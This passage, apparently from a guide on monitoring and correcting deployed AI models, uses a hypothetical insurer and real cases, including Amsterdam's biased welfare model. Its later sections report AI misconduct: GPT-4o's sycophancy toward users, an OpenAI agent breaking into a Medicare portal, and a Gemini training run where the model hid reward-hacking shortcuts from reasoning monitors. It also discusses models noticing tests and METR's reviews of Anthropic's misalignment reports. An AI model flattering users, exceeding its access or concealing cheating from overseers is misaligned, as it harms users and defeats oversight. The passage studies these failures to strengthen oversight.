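Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on every measure except the last. The city chose to equalise the second, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals, and women more often than men.

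The city reweighted the training data to correct the model. Among past cases that deserved investigation, it gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more, and it did the reverse among the other cases. The nationality gap almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the share of wrong flags had grown, and so had the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't checked. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) warns, based on simulations, that the harms of reweighting don't appear in overall accuracy or in measures of parity. It recommends comparing each group's error rates before and after.

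In 2023, the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction:

| | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than the old process and was no better at picking the right ones. Lighthouse Reports suggested that the cut-off was too low, which the city could easily have fixed, but it found the reversed bias harder to explain.

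The 22% difference may be partly due to chance. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, the difference would be 3.3 percentage points, which is smaller than the margin of error of about 3.6 points. Accounts differ on whether the city still had a baseline. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so a comparison was no longer possible. The Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications in parallel. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry describes staff checking applications after the model had flagged them, which wouldn't provide an independent comparison.

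The project team wanted about 12 more months, but its manager, Paul de Koning, acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

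He was right by the test above. The city had no current evidence that unequal treatment was within an acceptable range, and the control meant to prevent it had failed. The model also offered no benefit that could justify continuing to use it on live applicants. A longer trial without consequences for applicants, like the one before the pilot, would have been a reasonable alternative. That would not have satisfied the committee of welfare recipients and advocates, which had called in March 2022 for the project to end. The committee considered it disproportionate to screen everyone when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

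The risk was still unmanaged after the city stopped the model, however. Applications went back to caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias but postponed it several times.

The Algorithm Register now lists Smart Check as out of use. However, the entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the pre-pilot claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

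## Choosing and carrying out the response

After declaring a risk unmanaged, its owner has to decide how far to restrict the model. NIST lists four ways to respond to a risk: mitigate, avoid, transfer or accept it. The owner can't accept a risk above the tolerance, because only the board can raise that limit. Transferring the risk, for example through a supplier's warranty, may recover the insurer's money but won't get a customer paid any sooner. The remaining options are to reduce the harm or stop the use that causes it.

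### From closer monitoring to withdrawal

The table runs from the mildest response to the strongest, with rough times for the insurer.

| Response | Time to take effect | What it can fix | Side effects | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Days | Doubt about the size or cause of a problem | Harm continues | Whether it led to a decision by a set date |
| Different cut-off | Hours, after a test on labelled claims | Too many errors of one kind | More errors of the other kind | Both kinds of error, by group, in new random claims |
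| Human review of some claims | Days, if staff are free | Errors in claims that staff can pick out | Longer waits; reviewers' own mistakes | Share of the model's errors that reviewers catch |
| Exclusion of a use or a type of claim | Hours to days | A fault confined to that use or type | Slower service for the people excluded | Decision log; waits for excluded claims |
| Earlier version | Hours to a day, if it still runs | A fault that came with an update | Loss of the update's improvements | Fixed test claims, then new random ones |
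| Retraining | Weeks to months | Drift in the relation between claim details and outcome | New faults; old baseline no longer applies | Randomly reviewed claims kept out of training |
| Suspension | Minutes to switch off, weeks to staff | Harm from new decisions, whatever the cause | Everyone depends on the fallback | Errors and waits under the fallback |
| Withdrawal | Months | A use that nobody can make acceptable | Permanent loss of the benefits | Whether any other system still uses the scores |

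The owner doesn't have to try these in order, but closer monitoring alone isn't enough once an indicator has reached its limit.

Changing the cut-off is quick and cheap, but it can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Suppose the insurer raises the score that sends a claim to investigation, and the model then pays another 500 claims immediately, of which 300 are valid. Wrongful delays fall by 300, but wrongful payments rise by 200. Total errors fall by only 100, and whether customers are better off depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A separate cut-off for group B could quickly close a gap between the groups, but it would treat individuals differently because of their group, so the insurer needs legal advice first.

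Returning to an earlier version works only if the insurer kept everything that version needs, including its cut-off and the code that prepares its inputs. With a rented model, the supplier must also still offer that version. Returning to an earlier version doesn't fix errors caused by changes in the outside world. If honest repair bills have risen, the old model will be just as likely as the new one to flag them as suspicious.

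### Full suspension or partial restriction

In a normal month the model pays 15,920 of the 20,000 claims immediately, so suspending it would send those claims to people. If each needs a 15-minute check, that is 3,980 hours of work, or about 31 full-time staff at 130 hours of casework a month. If the insurer can find only ten, they would clear 5,200 claims in the first month. The remaining 10,720 would take them about two more months, before they start on any new claims.

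Suppose the March alarm came from an update that wrongly delays 1,000 more honest phone claims a month, raising the error rate from 8% to 13%. Suspension would stop the faulty decisions, but about 14,000 honest customers who still get their money at once would have to join the queue, alongside the 1,000 customers that suspension was meant to help.

A narrower response is to have someone check each phone claim the model flags before it goes to investigation, which doesn't delay any other claims. On the earlier figures, the model normally flags 1,728 phone claims a month, and the fault raises this to 2,728, which takes about five people to check. If they recognise nine in ten of the wrongly flagged claims, 900 customers get their money within a day or two, and the error rate falls to about 8.5%.

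Excluding phone claims from the model altogether would be worse. It would delay the phone claims that the model still pays immediately, and it would affect group B most because that group makes more of them.

The partial restriction works because the insurer knows where the fault is. If errors had risen across all types of claim for no known reason, the insurer would have no obvious subset to check, and suspension would be the better choice. Suspension would also be better if the model were exposing medical details, or if the staff who check its decisions had stopped catching its mistakes.

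### Staffing and rehearsing the fallback

An organisation without a working fallback will be reluctant to switch its model off, even when the evidence against it is strong. NIST's playbook recommends checking that risk teams have the resources to consider manual and partly automated alternatives. For the insurer, that means knowing which ten people would move, who would do their usual work and how long they could keep going.

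The fallback needn't be entirely manual. Suppose half of all claims are for less than £300. A simple rule could pay those at once if the policy is valid, leaving 10,000 for staff to handle, about 5,900 more than usual. This would require between 11 and 12 extra staff instead of 31. Fraudsters would eventually learn the threshold, so the rule is better used for a few weeks than for a year.

Rehearsals reveal problems that a written plan doesn't. Staff who haven't assessed a claim for two years may have lost their system access as well as their skill, and some payment rules may exist only in the model's software. Once a quarter, the insurer could send a random tenth of one day's claims to the fallback team. It should record how long the switch took, how long each claim took and, over several rehearsals, how often the team was wrong for each group. Without these measurements, the insurer can't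 tell whether switching to the fallback reduces the harm.

### What software may do alone

An automatic response is suitable when it is quick to reverse, affects few people and does little harm if the alarm is false. Software can safely block an agent from opening an unrelated customer's file, stop a single run, or send flagged phone claims for an extra check. It could also restore the previous version if failed requests jump within an hour of an update. Each automatic response needs a cap. For example, if there are more extra checks than staff can handle in a day, the software should alert a manager instead of letting claims pile up unnoticed.

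A person should decide whether to suspend the claims model, because a false alarm would delay thousands of payments. A person should also decide whether to change a cut-off, release a retrained model or exclude a type of customer, since these choices determine who bears the remaining errors. But if the assistant appears to be revealing medical details, software should switch it off at once, because customers can phone instead.

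Only a person should be able to restart the model, after confirming that the criteria for closing the case have been met. Because someone needs to be reachable, the insurer should name a deputy for nights and holidays and let either person act without permission from the department that benefits from the model. If neither responds within, for example, an hour, the software could apply the narrowest restriction available and keep calling them.

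### When retraining repeats the fault

The labels used to retrain an out-of-date model may come from the old model's own decisions. In a normal month the insurer wrongly pays 760 of the roughly 4,000 claims that deserve investigation, and nobody reviews most of those payments. If the insurer labels every paid claim without a complaint as honest, almost a fifth of the claims that deserved investigation become examples of what to pay. That adds about 9,100 wrong examples a year, and a new model that fits them well will repeat the old one's mistakes.

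The new model will also look accurate if the insurer tests it on labels from the same source, because agreeing with its predecessor raises its score. The fault in phone claims could persist in a similar way if hurried investigators recorded honest claims as suspicious because the model had flagged them.

The random re-review supplies 6,000 labels a year that don't depend on the old model's decisions. The insurer should reserve some of these for testing only. It can use the rest to correct or reweight the larger set, and should treat unreviewed payments as unlabelled. Before release, the new model should run alongside the current one for a few weeks without affecting decisions, so that staff can review claims on which the two disagree. This comparison won't catch mistakes that both models make, so the random sample is still necessary.

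### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its ChatGPT assistant, and reversed the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test that compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't specifically report sycophancy. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy,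 although the company had discussed the risk and was researching related problems. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the new version.

Those numbers were poorly suited to finding this fault, because people often like being agreed with, and their approval helped the model pass its test. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded the model in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

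The reversal was fast:

- **Thursday 24 April:** the rollout begins.
- **Friday 25 April:** the rollout is complete, and staff start monitoring early use and feedback.
- **Sunday 27 April:** it is clear that the behaviour is unacceptable. Late that night, OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm.
- **Monday 28 April:** a full return to the previous version begins. It takes about 24 hours, partly to avoid causing new faults.

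Changing the instructions was a quick, partial fix that allowed time for a slower, complete one. The complete fix was possible because the previous version was still available. Ordinary users still had the faulty version for about four days, and withdrawing it could not undo anything they had already done on its advice.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as sycophancy and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try updates first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not proactively announced this update because it expected the effect to be minor. OpenAI made these commitments a week after the event, so they don't show whether the new process works better.

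The insurer could adopt one of them cheaply. If experienced claims handlers say that an update seems wrong even though the error rate looks fine, the owner should have to review extra claims of the kind that worries the handlers before releasing the update.

### Reducing energy use

When emissions reach their limit, the insurer has some gentler options than switching the model off.

**Smaller models** can handle the easy cases. Suppose a model that uses 0.5 Wh per claim processes all 20,000 claims, settles 14,000 and passes the other 6,000 to the existing model, which uses 5 Wh per claim. Computing falls from 100 kWh a month to 40, and emissions from 48 kg to about 19 kg. Adding the smaller model is as significant a change as introducing any other new model, so the insurer needs a new baseline and should check especially for errors among the 14,000 claims that the larger model no longer processes.

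**Caching** means storing the results of work for reuse. The assistant could keep a processed copy of the standard policy text instead of processing it again for every question. Someone must clear the copy when the policy changes, or customers will get outdated answers. Answers about individual claims shouldn't go into a shared store.

**Shifting load** moves work to a time or place with cleaner electricity. This suits retraining and monthly reports, but not decisions that customers are waiting for. It reduces emissions without reducing electricity use. Moving work to another region can also increase water use in a dry area.

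**Declining low-value uses** can reduce emissions the most. If the insurer used the agent described earlier to double-check flagged claims, restricting it to the 1,000 claims closest to the cut-off would cut the agent's emissions from 245 kg of CO2 a month to 60 kg. That reduction of 185 kg is almost four times the claims model's emissions. The insurer would still have to check how many wrongful delays the agent no longer catches.

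After any of these changes, staff should check that the rebound effect hasn't cancelled out the saving.

### Correcting past decisions

Restricting the model protects future customers but doesn't help those it has already delayed. Suppose the faulty update went live on 1 February and the extra checks began in mid-April. At 1,000 additional wrongful delays a month, about 2,500 people would already have been affected.

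The insurer can find most of them from its records. The version stamps identify about 6,800 phone claims that the faulty version flagged. Staff can run the earlier version on the same claims and pick out those it would have paid. People should then confirm the result, starting with customers who are still waiting. This method finds harm that the update caused, but misses anyone whom both versions wrongly delayed.

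The insurer should also reopen cases that appear finished. Some customers will have withdrawn an honest claim or accepted a lower payment because they needed the money. These customers may never have known that a model was involved, so they are unlikely to ask for a review. Staff also need to remove false suspicions from customers' files, the training data and any system that received them. Otherwise, the first investigation could trigger another one, even after the customer has received an apology.

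Compensation should cover what the delay cost, such as interest and the hire of a replacement phone. Asking 2,500 people to prove small losses would be slow, and many wouldn't reply. The insurer could pay everyone a fixed sum and let people with larger losses claim more. At its earlier estimate of £60 of harm per wrong decision, the fixed payments would come to £150,000. Charging that cost to the department that runs the model would give its managers a reason to act sooner next time.

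About a sixth of the phone claims come from group B, although it makes only a tenth of all claims. If the fault affected phone claims evenly, about 420 of the 2,500 customers belong to group B. The insurer should check that a similar share of the payments reaches group B, because letters and phone calls may work less well for some groups.

Wrongful payments are harder to correct. The insurer shouldn't demand money back from customers just because it should have investigated their claims and didn't, since many of those claims may have been honest. It should reopen a claim only if it has specific evidence of fraud.

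### Corrective action and incident reports in the EU

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to act when something goes wrong. The insurer would have this duty if it built a model to price life insurance.

Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider with reason to consider that its system doesn't comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers and importers. If the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, the provider must immediately investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authorities. The provider can therefore choose between roughly the same responses as in the table above, but can't wait for proof of non-compliance.

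Deployers must suspend the use of a system that may present such a risk. They must also report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" here as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

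The deadlines for providers are on the European Commission's *Article 73* page:

| Event | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | 15 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. In general, the provider must report immediately once it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The deadlines run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so slow communication between them can use up much of the time. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

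A rollback can conflict with the investigation. Article 73 requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The European Commission draft includes software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data and modified logs among these alterations. The provider doesn't need the authorities' permission, so it can save a copy of the model, settings and logs, send a short notice, and then restore the earlier version. This could take less than an hour if someone has prepared the notice in advance.

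Financial companies have a narrower duty to report. Where other EU law already requires equivalent reporting, Article 73 covers only infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The draft applies this to credit scoring and to pricing life and health insurance, because financial companies already report major computer incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. It also limits reportable infringements to those that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". A pricing model that discriminated against a few hundred people might therefore go unreported, even though the Act's definition doesn't mention scale. If the insurer's assistant revealed medical details, data protection law would separately require the insurer to notify the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach was unlikely to put people at risk.

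Article 73 formally started to apply on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. Like Article 72, it has no practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules start. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives 2 December 2027 as the start of reporting for stand-alone systems. The final guidance was due in August 2025 but had not appeared by the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Details such as the 24-hour rule could still change.

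### The Australian Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient or client records, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026).

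The government didn't hear about the breach for 84 days. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on press reports and OpenAI's own statement, gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers it while reviewing earlier training and testing |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the responsible agency |
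| 11 September | Someone at the agency reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity authority |
| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details |

About eight weeks of the delay came from slow detection. For almost four more weeks, OpenAI knew about the access but didn't tell the agency, because it wanted to finish its investigation and provide a detailed account. OpenAI later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Once notified, the agency took 12 days to ask for details.

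The known direct harm was limited, but the delay created other problems. According to OpenAI, the agent had made the server run instructions through a public interface without an account or password. Until OpenAI told the agency, it had no reason to look for that weakness, and anyone else who found it could have used it. Investigators also had to reconstruct events from records that were nearly three months old.

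The EU's reporting rules wouldn't have covered this case. If they had, a report would have been due fifteen days from mid-August, around the end of the month, and an incomplete one would have met the deadline.

The insurer should send a first notice as soon as it has good reason to believe that its system has harmed someone outside the company. The notice should state what happened and when, what the insurer still doesn't know, and when it will send more information. The insurer should email the notice to a named person and also phone them, and keep trying until someone confirms that they have read it.

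## Testing whether the process works

Six months without an alarm can mean that the model is fine or that the monitoring is broken, and the paperwork may look the same either way. An auditor, a regulator or the insurer's own team can find out which by deliberately introducing a problem or by checking what people did about a real one.

### Planting a fault

The most direct test is to introduce a known fault and time how long it takes anyone to notice. The fault should go into a copy of the records, so no customer suffers. To imitate the faulty phone update, the insurer could copy a month of its decision log, change 1,000 immediate payments for phone claims into investigations, and run the copy through its usual monitors. The alerts should go to the people who normally receive them, so the drill also tests whether anyone reads them.

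The team should write down beforehand what it expects. Here the share of claims sent to investigation rises from about 20% to 25%, which a daily chart should show within a day or two. The monthly re-review is slower, because at a true error rate of 13% it has only about an even chance of reaching the limit of 65 errors in any one month. The process has therefore failed the test if the daily chart shows no rise within a week, but not merely because the re-review stays below its limit for a month.

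Some of the copies should contain no fault, because otherwise a monitor that raises an alarm about everything would pass. Other copies should contain different faults, such as extra delays only in group B, doubled electricity readings, or a month with no re-review results. The missing results test whether anyone notices that evidence has stopped arriving.

The reviewers need testing too. From the approval check, the insurer has 400 claims that the model is known to have got wrong. Suppose staff mix 100 of them into the re-review over several months, and reviewers recognise only 80 as errors. They are missing one error in five, so when they find their usual 40 errors in 500 claims, the true number could be about 50, which is the edge of the tolerance. The real miss rate may be higher, since somebody has already spotted all the errors used in the test.

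Controls can fail for a long time if nobody tests them. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic left its filters against bioweapons requests off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. A daily test through the same channel, using a harmless message that the filters should block, would probably have exposed the gap on the first day.

Outsiders may find weaknesses that a system's builders overlook. A staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring and security that Anthropic uses for its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

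A drill is less informative if its subjects recognise it. Staff who know the date will watch their screens, so only one or two people should know, and they must be able to end the drill before anyone restricts the real model. AI models can also recognise tests. In a March review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models, METR (2026) disagreed with the company mainly about how sensitive its tests were, because the models might notice they were being tested.

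Catching a few planted faults is weak evidence that the process works. If the insurer catches all five planted faults, its process could still miss as many as 45% of similar faults.

### Replaying incidents and rehearsing a shutdown

A replay uses a real incident instead of an invented one. Staff run the old records through today's monitors in their original order, with each label arriving as late as it did then. If the label for a June claim came in August, the monitors can't use it when the replay reaches July. Staff should also set some incidents aside when they choose limits, because a monitor tuned to catch last year's storm may still miss a new one.

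The insurer can test its monitoring against other organisations' incidents, even without their data. In an afternoon, it can work out which of its indicators would have changed if its assistant had started flattering customers, as GPT-4o did. If none would have, the monitoring has a gap.

The quarterly fallback rehearsal described earlier tests whether staff can do the model's work. An auditor should also test whether the person with authority to stop the model can stop it. For example, the auditor could phone the deputy at night, without warning, and ask them to switch off a test copy protected by the same permissions as the real model. The auditor should measure the time from the phone call to the last automated decision, then check whether any other system is still using the model's scores.

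### Following one alarm to the end

The auditor, not the insurer, should pick which alarm to follow. Suppose it is the March re-review, with 68 errors. The auditor would:

1. recount the errors from the reviewers' original entries;
2. find out from the email system when the alert went out and who opened it;
3. check that staff drew the fresh sample of 500 claims at random and before the decision;
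4. read the decision, its reasons and its editing history;
5. look in the decision log for the change itself, in this case flagged phone claims going to an extra check;
6. confirm that the case closed on the evidence the rule required, which was no more than 130 errors in 1,500 new claims.

The fifth step is most likely to expose a process that exists only on paper. A register can record "extra checks introduced" when no claim ever went through an extra check. It is also suspicious if someone wrote all the entries in the week before the audit, or raised a limit just after a reading came close to it.

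The auditor should also use the raw records to recalculate the figures for a month with no alarms, and should pick a change in the log, such as a new cut-off, and ask what prompted it. These checks can reveal alarms that should have gone off but didn't, which the auditor would miss by only following up the alarms that did.

### Harms that outsiders noticed first

Someone should establish who first noticed each harm from the past year. If the organization learned about most of them from customers or journalists, the process isn't working, even if its charts look good.

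Comparing two lists of harmful faults can also give a rough idea of how many are on neither. Suppose the insurer's monitors found 12 faults that harmed customers, and complaints and press reports revealed eight, four of which the monitors had also found. The insurer then knows of 16 faults. The monitors found half of the eight that outsiders reported. If they also found half of all faults, there were 24, and eight are still unknown.

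This method, which ecologists use to count animals, assumes that being on one list doesn't make a fault more likely to be on the other. In practice, large faults are easier for everyone to find, so the true number of unknown faults is probably higher than the estimate.

### Five measures of the process

The table adds some invented figures to the same year, in which the insurer had 24 alarms, half of them false.

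| Measure | Definition | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first harmful decision to the alarm | 58 days for the phone fault | Leaves out harms that nobody has found |
| Time to act | From the alarm to the first real reduction in harm | 15 days for the phone fault | Looks short if the clock stops at the decision |
| Share of harms found internally | Known harms that staff or monitors found before outsiders did | 10 of 16 (63%) | Rises if complaining becomes harder |
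| False alarms per true one | False alarms divided by true alarms | 12 / 12 = 1 | Falls if staff loosen the limits |
| Share of alarms closed without action | Alarms that led to no change, divided by all alarms | 11 of 24 (46%) | Mixes false alarms with neglected true ones |

The first two rows assume that the faulty phone update went live on 1 February, the alarm came on 31 March and the extra checks began on 15 April. About four in five of the customers wrongly delayed by the update were in the queue before the alarm, so detecting the fault sooner would have helped far more people than acting faster after the alarm. The daily chart could have detected it in February.

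The last measure is meaningless until someone separates the false alarms from the true ones. If nine of the 11 alarms closed without action were false, the insurer was right to close those nine, but it did nothing about the other two, which were one in six of its true alarms.

With so few cases, the insurer should report counts as well as percentages, and the longest detection time as well as the median. It should also report the results of its drills, because a very safe model might have three false alarms a year and no true ones, and then only planted faults can show whether the monitors would detect a real problem.

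### What is known about practice

Evidence about how organisations monitor their models is poor. Rao and colleagues describe pre-launch testing as common, but their workshops can't show what share of organisations monitor their models afterwards, or how often monitoring leads to a change. The participants had chosen to discuss monitoring, so they probably do more of it than most.

Many organisations may not know what to look for. Ziosi and colleagues report that most don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. The same researchers leave monitoring and review out of their catalogue of open problems in risk management to keep its scope manageable.

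In a survey, it would be more useful to ask organisations when they last took a reading, who read it, and what they last changed because of one than to ask "Do you monitor your AI?" Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any type of measurement after launch, so an organisation that had taken one measurement could truthfully answer yes.

There is even less evidence that monitoring reduces harm. Many of the studies described earlier show that a method can detect a fault, usually one the researchers introduced themselves. Few test monitoring in live use, and detection helps customers only if somebody then fixes the fault. Amsterdam's pilot and the GPT-4o update show that organisations sometimes act on what they find after launch. But cases like these become known because somebody acted, so they can't be used to estimate how often organisations fail to act.

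Comparing organisations with and without monitoring doesn't settle the question either, because those that look for harm will record more of it. A fairer test would introduce monitoring to the insurer's product lines in random order and have the same independent reviewers measure errors in all of them. Until someone does this, the case for monitoring rests mainly on the argument that an organisation can't correct a harm it doesn't know about. That is a good argument for having some monitoring, but it doesn't show how much is worth paying for.

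### How indicators decay

Rewarding people for improving an indicator can make it unreliable, as with the bonuses for short waits, but the same can happen without any bad intent. Suppose the insurer trains 20 versions of its model, all with a true error rate of 8%, and tests each on 500 claims. If their mistakes are independent, the best version will show an error rate of about 5.7% by luck. Reporting that figure would suggest a large improvement, but the version would still have an error rate of 8% on new claims. The insurer can avoid this mistake by testing the chosen version on claims that weren't used to choose it.

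Training a model against an indicator is more dangerous, because the model can learn to avoid triggering the indicator while still causing the harm. For example, some AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating, such as passing a software test without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for such cheating was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

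Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's full safety report. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61%, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and that number also grew by 26%. Silent shortcuts would increase from 112 to about 459, while the ones it mentioned would fall from 888 to about 801. Someone monitoring the model by reading only its reasoning would see a modest improvement, while someone counting suspicious words would see a huge one.

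This was one small run, and none of Google's production models came from it. But the evidence that the penalty caused the change is fairly good, because discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, lists the same mistake, exposing reasoning to grading pressure, among the company's problems.

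The insurer could make the same mistake with its assistant. If it penalised the assistant for writing "not sure" in internal notes, the assistant would probably use those words less often without becoming more reliable, and reviewers would lose a useful warning. The insurer should keep at least one indicator of each harm that it doesn't use in training or to set bonuses. If the other indicators improve and that one doesn't, the others probably no longer track the harm.

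### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In one section of its August 2026 report on the risks from its models, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Misalignment means that a model acts on goals its developer didn't intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

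The METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The public version left out some examples that METR had seen, which led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

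Under the test used for the insurer, a low risk is managed only if its controls work. If Anthropic's models are safe mainly because of what they can't do, that protection weakens as the models become more capable. An insurer would be in a similar position if its error rate were low only because this year's claims happened to be easy.

Jurkovic and colleagues call the review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

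Much more access gave METR a better view in a second project, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. This left the public less able to check METR's reasoning. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted.

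The reviewers could still disagree publicly. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Similarly, an insurer's outside reviewer might conclude that customers are safe for now but that somebody should have started an investigation.

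### Internal and outside reviewers

Internal reviewers know the system, can see everything, and can start the same day. They can also be candid, as Anthropic was when it downgraded its own February verdict and disclosed that its bioweapons filters had been off. Outside reviewers need time to learn the system, and they depend on what the company shows them. METR, for example, used internal papers, written answers and interviews with staff for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

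Insiders, however, have to consider their careers and colleagues, and they share the assumptions behind the work they are checking. An outsider is freer to say that a conclusion is right but the argument for it is weak. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it agreed with the conclusion of an earlier Anthropic report only because of evidence that appeared later, and that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. An internal reviewer who already believed the conclusion might not have noticed that the report's evidence was weak.

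Outside reviewers may also ask about decisions that a company prefers not to discuss, though the evidence here is one commentator's comparison of two accounts of a single incident. OpenAI and an outside team from METR and Redwood each published an account of the security incident known as the Hugging Face hack. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) criticises OpenAI's account for a lack of self-reflection about decisions and safety culture, and describes the outside account as far more revealing.

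A reviewer from outside the company may still lack independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that such ties could disqualify an accountant from an audit.

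The October review is some evidence against the charge, since METR criticised Anthropic's methods quite sharply. But even a critical review can't show which questions the reviewers were too friendly to ask, and the objection about revocable access still stands. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also contains a review by Claude, the company's own model, which is even harder to count as independent.

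The insurer needs both internal and outside reviewers. Its internal auditors can run the drills and follow alarms throughout the year, provided they don't report to the head of claims. Once a year, an outside reviewer should choose an alarm, a quiet month and a set of claims to check again. The board should appoint and pay this reviewer for a fixed term that managers can't cut short after a bad result. The contract should also let the reviewer tell regulators and customers, at least in general terms, what the insurer removed from the published findings.
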